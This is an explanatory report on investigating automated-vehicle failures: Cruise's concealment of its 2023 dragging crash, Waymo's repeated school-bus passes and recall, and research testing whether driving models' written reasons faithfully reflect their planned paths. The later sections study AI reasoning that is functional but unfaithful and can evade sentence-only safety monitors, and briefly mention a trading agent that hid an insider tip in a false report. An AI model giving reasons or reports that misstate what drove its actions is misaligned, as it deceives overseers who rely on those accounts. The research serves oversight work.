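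According to Cruise's own published investigation, NHTSA asked by e-mail before the meeting how the car behaved after the impact and whether the car or its remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath. In a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue", but the team decided to play the full video and answer questions if asked. During the meeting with NHTSA, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", even hours after senior staff knew that this was misleading.

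The written reports are harder to excuse, since they didn't depend on a connection that could fail. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* notes that the one-day report had to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of another ten days after the accident. NHTSA found the omission by watching the full video, which Cruise had sent it on the first day. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

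The consequences came from several directions:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the company had failed to disclose the second movement.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report regularly on its operations. It maintained that it had made a reasonable review in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.
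- In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, during which prosecutors could revive the case if it broke them.

Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding is hard to reconcile with the later criminal charge. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, they include details that damage Cruise, which makes their account of what it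 left out fairly credible.

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing permission to operate hurt it far more. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its staff.

### What a log must hold

Both crashes show that a log of sensor readings and final commands would leave out much of the explanation. An investigator also needs:

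- every label and predicted path, including those the system later replaced, since the last label in Tempe gives no hint of the earlier changes
- any action that the system considered and held back, such as the second of suppressed braking
- the map, the software version and the limits in force at the time
- everything until the car has come to rest for good
- what the people involved could see and what they did, whether they were in the car or at a remote centre

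Video cannot replace the other evidence. In the recording from Uber's forward-facing camera, the woman seems to emerge from the dark only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than the recording suggested. During a slow drive towards the spot, a police officer could see a colleague, who was standing in for the woman, from 194 metres away.

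Cruise's full video showed the dragging, but in one of nine small pictures playing at once. Cruise's staff relied on the idea that "the video speaks for itself" in their meetings with officials, but a Cruise vice-president who helped present it to the San Francisco mayor's office later said that she had not noticed the dragging. A company that hands over a log should also provide a written account of the main events, with times, so that a reader can check each one.

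### Who must be able to read it

After the Cruise crash, police officers let the company take away the car, which held the complete record, instead of impounding it. In exchange, the company gave them a copy of the 14-second video, an extract that omitted the dragging. At the time, the officers had no way of knowing what was missing.

Regulators and accident investigators therefore need the original data soon after a crash, along with software that can display it. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the crash frame by frame with the company's own viewing program, and relied on its employees to explain how the system worked. A regulator who had the raw files but no such program could not read the log.

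A second record that the company did not make also helps. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's factory-fitted control units and found them consistent. But the Volvo units did not record labels or predicted paths, so investigators had to trust Uber's data for the most important part of the explanation. Storing a sealed copy of the company's data with an outside body as the car drives would make later alterations easier to detect.

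Cruise's own staff also had trouble accessing the record. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the data. Later, Quinn Emanuel could tell who had opened the database of photos from the scene but not which photos they had viewed, and a forensic review could not determine for certain which video Cruise had played to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A company that wants to be able to prove it was candid should keep a record of what it showed and who saw it.

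The public can read Exponent's conclusion that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, but little of the reasoning behind it, because Cruise removed many of the relevant passages as confidential business information. A regulator deciding whether the cars can go back on the road should be able to read those passages, even if trade secrets may be a good reason to keep them from competitors.

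## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses: explaining a repeated error

While the Tempe and San Francisco investigators each had one crash to explain, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had to explain the same mistake many times. Its driverless cars kept passing school buses that had stopped for children, even after the company said it had fixed the software.

While children get on or off a US school bus, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign attached to the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus displays these signals.

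### The first reports and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The road safety regulator NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

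In Austin, Texas, cameras on the school buses record vehicles that pass illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a 20 November letter from the school district's lawyers, counts 19 passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Waymo refused, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database.

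Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and no car had to go back to a garage because Waymo had already installed new software between 5 and 17 November. Some of the five cars that passed buses after 5 November may therefore still have had the old version.

### What happened after the fix

Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 1 December, two weeks after the company finished updating its fleet. By mid-January 2026 the school district had counted 24 such passes, according to School Transportation News. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry that month and later expanded it to include a pass that happened on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports.

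On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that NHTSA will investigate their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. The blog adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and "received no citations since March".

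### Waymo's explanations

The bus in Atlanta was partly blocking the driveway that the car was leaving, and Waymo explained the pass by saying that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, gives a different cause. The company says its software tries not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the road.

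The new software prioritised waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. The report does not mention correcting the mistaken prediction. It says the update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which change had which effect. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same weakness.

Waymo's explanation implies that these passes should have begun around mid-September and ended by 17 November. This fits the company's evidence, since the first event it knows of took place on 22 September and the 12 citations it links to the fault date from 25 September to 14 November. But the Austin district counted 19 passes, so at least seven are not among those citations. The recall report does not say whether those passes had another cause or never led to a citation.

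### The remote agent's answer

Neither explanation fits what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to the company's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

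The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. The person advises and the car acts, which is the reverse of a system advising a person. Still, the remote agent was the last person who could have kept the car where it was, and the agent's wrong answer removed a caution that the software had applied correctly.

The agent's mistake explains why the car moved, but NTSB's preliminary account leaves out what the agent could see, how long the agent had to look, and why the software needed the agent's answer. It also doesn't explain why one wrong answer was enough to release the car while the stop arms were out. An engineer would want to know how often agents get this question wrong and whether the software ever overrides their answers. If Waymo treated the case only as one employee's error, it could retrain that employee and still leave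 the system open to the same mistake by another agent.

### What NHTSA asked Waymo

NHTSA's first questions came on 24 November 2025, when an official, Topka (2025), asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. The formal questions followed on 3 December in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

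Some of NHTSA's requests were for explanations of single actions. For each incident, Waymo had to give the causes and briefly explain how the system made its decisions. It also had to supply video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, showing the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Specifying the length makes sense after Cruise's 14-second extract. If remote staff were involved, NHTSA wanted video of that too.

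Others concern the policy:

- By what criteria may the software or a remote agent decide that a car can proceed despite a stopped school bus?
- Does the system treat school buses differently in different places?
- How does it detect and classify a stopped bus?
- How many stopped school buses has each car encountered?

The last of these may be the most useful, because without it nobody can turn a count of violations into an error rate.

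### Why a repeated error needs a policy explanation

Waymo's accounts of Atlanta and of the autumn passes, and NTSB's account of 12 January, could all be correct, but a school district still couldn't use them to predict when the next car will pass a stopped bus. The bus's signals might be hidden, the software might misjudge whether the car is in the way, or an agent might give a wrong answer. There may also be causes that nobody has found.

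A policy explanation would list the conditions under which the cars fail to wait and how often each occurs. It would cover the remote staff as well as the software, since both affect what the car does. Waymo seems to have looked for more of these conditions after the recall. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in December the company collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals. Better recognition would not fix the fault described in the recall report, which affected cars that had already begun to stop for the bus.

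A district official told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But it is right in that a ticket changes one human driver's behaviour, whereas all Waymo cars on the same software release share a policy, so one car passing a stopped school bus is evidence about how the others would behave.

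A company can also restrict its cars before it has an explanation. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* treats this as a question of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a company intends its cars to drive. Waymo could have excluded school hours from that domain. When its cars had trouble around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to the recall report published by NHTSA.

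### The recall as a test

If Waymo's recall had removed the only cause, the passes should have stopped on 17 November 2025. They continued, so the stated cause was wrong, the new software failed to remove it, or there were other causes. The pass on 12 January supports the last possibility, because it involved a wrong answer from Michigan, which had nothing to do with priority vehicles.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix may be less damaging to Waymo than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while the later incidents may span nearly a year. Even if the fix had prevented three-quarters of the passes, most of the incidents could still have come after it.

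The Austin figures suggest that passes became rarer, though not at once. The district counted 19 in about the first 13 weeks of the school year and five more in the next eight, which included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. A column in School Transportation News gives a total of 25 after about seven months. This would fit a recall that removed one cause and later changes that dealt with others, but the numbers are too small to establish that explanation.

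### How many buses without a violation?

Suppose that Waymo's cars in one city meet 1,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally pass 1.5 of them, the weekly average in Austin. The error rate is then 0.0015, or one in 667. The figure of 1,000 is invented, because Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Carrier Management, 2026).

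If a fix changed nothing, the chance of meeting *n* buses in a row without a violation would be (1 − 0.0015)ⁿ, or about 5 per cent for 2,000 buses. Two weeks without a violation would therefore be fairly good evidence that the fix did something. But if the fix had removed only 90 per cent of the errors, two such weeks would still happen about 74 per cent of the time, so they cannot show that the problem is gone.

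In general, ruling out an error rate of *p* at this 5 per cent standard takes about 3/*p* encounters without a violation:

| What the company wants to show | Error rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix did something | 1 in 667 | 2,000 | 2 |
| It removed more than 90% of errors | 1 in 6,667 | 20,000 | 20 |
| It removed more than 99% of errors | 1 in 66,667 | 200,000 | 200 |

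One violation along the way would raise the number of encounters needed from 20,000 to about 32,000. The number of weeks does not depend on the invented figure for how many buses the cars meet. If they met twice as many, the same 1.5 passes would mean half the error rate, and the company would need twice as many clean encounters but would accumulate them twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that someone records every violation, that all encounters are equally risky and independent of one another, and that the software and the remote staff's procedures stay the same. None of these assumptions is quite true. Austin's buses have cameras, but Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders. If a fault appears only when the car calculates that it is blocking a bus, thousands of encounters without that calculation do not test the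 fix. A good explanation helps because it identifies the encounters that matter, which engineers can then recreate in simulation instead of waiting for them on the road.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. April to early November contains roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. If no citations meant no passes, that would be just about enough, based on the table, to show that the Austin rate had fallen by 90 per cent. But it would be evidence about the software and procedures of 2026, not the November 2025 update. Waymo's cars may now behave well around buses even if the recall did not fix the problem.

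### What Waymo's crash record settles

Waymo answers criticism over the buses partly by pointing to its overall safety. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside research body funded by insurers, also found a large advantage when it compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. This is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars reduces crashes overall, and a city deciding whether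 to allow them should give it a lot of weight.

Waymo's crash figures show very little about how its vehicles behave around school buses. The company reported no collisions in the bus incidents, so they would not affect its crash rate, however often they happened. Crash figures also describe the software that was running at the time. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the fault first appeared, by the company's own account, with the release of 20 August. Koopman raised this problem with the crash figures while it was still unclear whether the behaviour was new.

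Waymo's chief safety officer has also said he is confident that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal, 2026). Human drivers do set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger vehicles. But a calculation in the School Transportation News column puts Waymo's violations per vehicle at 65 times those of other cars in the Austin area, and Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The figure of 65 is almost certainly too high, because a robotaxi drives for much more of the day than a private car, and many of the area's 2.1 million vehicles may never meet one of the district's buses. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. NHTSA requested this number for Waymo in December 2025.

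## Driving models that write out their reasons

Waymo explained after the event why its vehicles had passed stopped school buses. Some newer driving models write a reason for a manoeuvre as they plan it, for example that the car is stopping because a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk. If such a sentence correctly described what produced the movement, the log would already contain an explanation of that single action when an investigator came to look for one. Researchers have tested this by changing the sentences and measuring whether the planned path changes too. Their results give little reason to rely on the sentences, although one of the most striking figures is weaker evidence than it first appears.

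### From camera images to a sentence and a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can write text about them, and outputs movements. The chip company NVIDIA publishes a family of such models for cars, called Alpamayo, which other companies can adapt.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper named after an early version, describes how the model works. Software cuts each camera image into small patches, turns them into lists of numbers, and adds a record of the car's recent motion and sometimes a navigation instruction. A language model uses this input to write its reasoning one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. A smaller network, the action expert, then plans the trajectory. It starts from a random series of accelerations and curves and refines them in ten steps into 64 future positions, a tenth of a second apart. Getting from images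 to trajectory takes about a tenth of a second.

### How the text can reach the planner

The sentence can only have caused the movement if the part of the model that plans the path uses it. Designers have connected text and path in three ways:

- The text can feed the planner. A model called AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes that each stand for a small movement, so every code depends partly on the words before it.
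- The text and the path can come from a shared internal state. Alpamayo's action expert reads the numbers that the language model computed while it processed the images, the car's motion and its own sentence. In another model, ORION, the planner receives a numerical summary from the language model instead of the words.
- The text and the path can be parallel outputs. OmniDrive plans its path in a separate part of the network that does not use the written reasoning at all.

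In OmniDrive, the written reasoning cannot have caused the movement, though it might still describe the cause correctly. In AutoVLA and Alpamayo, the text can influence the path, but the planners also receive camera data, so the text may have very little influence. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA, the developer of Alpamayo, reviewed 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They found that written reasoning is easy to inspect but only weakly tied to action, and they warn that it may be a rationalisation if a separate planner produced the movement.

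### Alpamayo's chain of causation

Alpamayo's reasoning is usually a single sentence, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation". It names a driving decision and what in the scene led to it, such as moving slightly to the right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. NVIDIA wanted to avoid the faults of earlier collections, where some explanations gave vague advice to be cautious, some mentioned the sunny weather, and some cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

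To create training examples, labellers study recordings of human driving and find the moment just before the driver changed what the car was doing. They look for causes only in the two seconds before that moment. They use the six seconds after it to choose the driver's decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding, changing lanes and stopping at a red light. Then they write a sentence linking the causes to the decision. AI models such as GPT-5 label most of the 700,000 clips, and people label the rest.

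The model therefore learns from guesses by other people and other models about why a human driver acted. The driver may have had a different reason, and the model's own path may depend on something different from both. This training is useful because it teaches the model to name the kind of thing that usually explains a manoeuvre, but it doesn't teach the model to report what its own path depends on.

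NVIDIA argues that a model that reasons in words can consider alternatives before it acts, and that other software can check its reasoning while it drives. It also argues that people can read the reasons, and that engineers can score them and use the scores in training. In its guide to a later and much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA adds that seeing the reason next to the path helps engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. In its announcement of that model, the company promises customers "inspectable decisions", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its tools help vehicles "explain decisions, earn trust", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*.

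There is good evidence that learning from written reasons improves driving. *Alpamayo-R1* compares two copies of a small model on difficult scenes, one trained on paths alone and one trained on paths and reasons. Each copy predicted six paths per scene. The closest of the six was on average 0.99 metres from the human driver's path for the copy trained on paths alone, and 0.87 metres for the copy also trained on reasons. In simulated driving, the model with reasons also left the road 35 per cent less often.

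But reasoning can improve a model's driving without being a true account of its choices. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that improves performance functional, to distinguish it from faithful reasoning. A model also may not need written reasons to drive well. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo-1.5. The model scored higher than two versions of Alpamayo in NVIDIA's own simulator.

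### Editing the reasons

In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, published the most direct test so far. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasons, edited the text, and had the model plan a new path from the edited text and the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

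- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with meaningless dots of the same length.
- Swap: insert a decision that the model wrote for another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right.
- Negate: use a template to deny the decision, for example by stating that the road is clear when the model had written that it would stop for a pedestrian.

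Any change of wording might shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

D is the average distance between two paths, measured between the positions they give for the same moment. For paths *a* and *b* with *n* positions each, it is

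D(*a*, *b*) = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Suppose a mistaken decision moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres. The changed meaning then accounts for 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved. If blanking the images moves the path by 3 metres, the changed meaning has 20 per cent of that effect.

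They used 799 scenes from a public collection called DriveLM and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV collection, and ran each test three times. This table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras:

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Effect of blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.4 m |
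| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.6 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 3.2 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 3.3 m |

The paths that AutoVLA and ORION plan depend more on whether the planner receives ordinary text than on what the text means. Replacing AutoVLA's reasons with dots moved its path much further than inserting a decision from a different scene. Giving ORION a mistaken decision had no more effect than giving it a paraphrase. An investigator who read either model's reasons as the cause of its path would usually be wrong.

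Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its written reason. All three edits that changed the decision moved its path, and the mistaken decisions moved it by an average of 0.64 metres, or about 2 metres at the end of the path, which could matter a great deal in traffic. But deleting the sentence had no more effect than rewording it, so the model plans almost the same path without one. It seems that a false sentence can change the path, while the model's own sentence adds little to what the planner already has from the cameras. If so, any improvement from written reasons may come mostly from training on them, and little from writing them while driving.

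An earlier study by Song and others, which Manalu and colleagues review, supports the same conclusion. It compared driving models trained with and without various kinds of information and found that they could plan well without written reasoning but planned worse without the text inputs that came with each scene. Song and others called the reasoning a by-product, but because they compared differently trained models, they could not show whether any one model used what it wrote, which the KAIST edits can show.

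### Erasing the object that the sentence names

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the images and left the text alone. They took the object each model had given as its reason, erased it from every camera view along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

In the new texts, the models never wrote as if the erased object were still there, which shows that their reasons depend on what the cameras show and are not just stock phrases. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned almost the same path as before.

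Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur. They also did not erase objects that the sentence left unmentioned. Checking whether the path changed less in those cases would have helped to show whether the sentence names the right cause.

### Does the car go the way it stated?

In the simplest KAIST test, the researchers edited nothing. They took every scene in which a model wrote that it would go left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and in 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path agreed in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Tossing a coin would give about 78 agreements in 155 scenes, so Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction predicted where its path ended no better than chance.

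AutoVLA's reasons look excellent by this measure, even though the edits showed that their meaning has little influence on its path. This can happen because the text and the path depend on the same inputs. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction with the images, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn, without the sentence affecting the turn. Agreement between the text and the path is therefore poor evidence that the text influenced the path.

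The low figures for Alpamayo may reflect the test more than the model. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary shift to get past an obstacle, after which the car returns to its line. The path covers 6.4 seconds, so a car could do what the sentence described and be back in the middle of its lane by the end.

A bend in the road makes this worse. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If the road curves left with a radius of 300 metres, the car ends up about 6.8 metres to the left of its original heading (64² ÷ 600). A car that moved half a metre to the right to pass a parked truck would still end up more than six metres to the left, and the test would count this as a contradiction.

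AutoVLA's good score on the same collection does not remove this doubt. Its outputs included a direction in only 74 scenes, compared with 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, perhaps because AutoVLA mostly mentions turns while Alpamayo also mentions small nudges. A fairer test would measure the greatest sideways distance from the centre of the lane. Until someone does that, 71 out of 155 is not good evidence that Alpamayo misdescribes its steering.

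The curve of the road does not affect the editing results, because they compare two paths planned for the same scene.

### A car that ignores a false sentence

Another problem with treating the editing results as a fault is that a weak link between a model's written reasons and its actions may be much safer for passengers and pedestrians. Suppose the cameras show a pedestrian in the crosswalk and someone changes the model's sentence to say that the road is clear. A car that followed the sentence would hit the pedestrian. If the car followed its cameras instead, it would stop, and the KAIST measure would record only the weak link.

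Foutter and colleagues give the strictest definition of faithfulness. They call a model "mechanistically faithful" if its written reasoning is the only route from the images to the car's path. If someone changes the written decision from keeping the lane to turning right, the car must turn right, whatever the images show. The text of such a model would fully explain the path, but every error in the text would cause a driving error. Such a car is probably undesirable unless its written reasoning is almost always right.

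The objection is a good defence of the car's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. If the car would have stopped whatever the sentence stated, the sentence did not make it stop. The sentence could still be faithful in the ordinary sense of reporting what produced the action. A speedometer doesn't move the car, but it shows the correct speed because both depend on the wheels. Alpamayo's sentence might be accurate in the same way if the sentence and the path both came from the model's internal representation of the pedestrian. Researchers cannot settle that by editing the sentence, but they can by erasing objects from the images, if they measure the results more fully than the KAIST team did.

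The 19 per cent figure also does not mean that the text accounts for 19 per cent of the model's decision, because the two changes being compared differ in size. Blanking the cameras removes the model's entire view of the road, while reversing a small nudge should move the path by only a metre or so even if the planner follows the text completely. To find out how often the planner follows the text, researchers would have to count the scenes in which the new path carried out the false decision.

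Despite these objections, the study shows that a driving model can produce a sensible reason for a path it would have planned without that reason. For AutoVLA and ORION, the meaning of the text had a mostly negligible influence on the path. For Alpamayo-1.5, it had some influence but was not necessary. Investigators can use the stated reason as a clue about what to look for in the rest of the log, but they should not treat it as a finding. They could use the false report from the trading agent that hid its insider tip in much the same way.

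### How much one sentence leaves open

A sentence can also be true but explain very little. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Alpamayo's sentences and planned paths for 1,181 ordinary clips. They asked a language model to predict from each sentence alone whether the planned path would come to a stop, and it was right for 84.3 per cent of the clips.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 24.5 per cent of the paths came to a stop. Always guessing that the car would keep moving would have been right 75.5 per cent of the time. The sentences still contain information, since the car stopped in 64 per cent of cases when the language model predicted a stop, compared with 6 per cent when it predicted that the car would continue.

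Alpamayo used only 258 different sentences for the 1,181 clips, and 36.9 per cent of the clips had a sentence that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips. In those clips, the distance the car planned to travel ranged from 10 metres, at a crawl, to 208 metres, at motorway speed. The sentence may well be correct in all 245, but an investigator could not use it to find out why the car braked gently when it should have braked hard. The Tempe investigators needed labels and predicted paths at intervals of tenths of a second to answer that kind of question.

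Feng and colleagues also found that small changes to the camera images can make the planned path run into another vehicle without changing a word of the sentence the model writes. A safety monitor that reads only the sentences would therefore miss some dangerous plans.

### Questions about causes

Another way to test a driving model is to ask it what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the things a car's cameras show by their effect on what the car is doing. Suppose a car drives through a green light, past a parked car and a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk. The green light is "active" because it is the reason the car is proceeding. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they don't affect the car now but would affect it as soon as they stepped out. The parked car is a "distractor" because it is visible but irrelevant.

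The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such scenes and put them to ten driving models and three general-purpose models. They also compared the models' planned paths with those of human drivers. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four models did worse than random guessing, which would score about 46 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, 33.7 percentage points below the general-purpose model it was built on. So training it to drive seems to have damaged its ability to answer questions about causes.

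This is not quite a test of Alpamayo's own reasons. The model learned to write one sentence about its next move, and it may be bad at answering exam questions even if that sentence describes its driving well. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the size of the errors in the planned paths (−0.1). The model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and driving are "statistically decoupled", but 13 models are too few to establish that, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

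They also repeated a version of the editing test on a single scene. Replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones left its path unchanged. The KAIST study found a moderate average effect across 349 driving events, so this scene is probably one of many in which the text made no difference, and it doesn't show that the text never affects the path.

### Training reasons and actions to agree

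A model trained only to imitate its examples might write one thing and do another, so NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* adds a round of reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts. An AI judge scores the model's sentence from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. Software translates the planned path into simple motions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and gives the model 1 point if these match the behaviour in the sentence and 0 if they don't. The third part rewards paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. This training raised agreement between sentence and path by 37 per cent.

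The KAIST results suggest that reinforcement learning may also make the path depend more on the meaning of the written decision, though they compare only two models. According to Manalu and colleagues, the copy of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only imitation training, while Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Swapping in a decision from another scene had 2 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras in Alpamayo-R1 and 14 per cent in Alpamayo-1.5. For negated decisions, the figures were 3 and 18 per cent.

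A model rewarded for agreement between its sentence and its path can change the path to fit the sentence, or it can plan the path as before and learn to write a sentence that fits. In the second case, the sentence describes the path more accurately but doesn't better explain why the model chose it. The training may also remove a useful warning, since a mismatch between sentence and path is one of the few signs of trouble that an engineer can detect automatically.

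Foutter and colleagues tried to make agreement harder to fake. In their July 2026 study, a model writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision, and finally plans the path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links:

1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the decision follow from the justification?
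4. Does the path carry out the decision?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

Pinocchio learned from judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the examples, depending on the link. The researchers then trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. Its reward went up as its path got closer to the human driver's and as Pinocchio became more confident that each link was sound. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, alongside copies trained with other rewards:

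| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.1 m | 28% | 43% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.2 m | 43% | 59% |
| AI judge compares reasons with an expert's | 4.3 m | 58% | 65% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.3 m | 61% | 71% |

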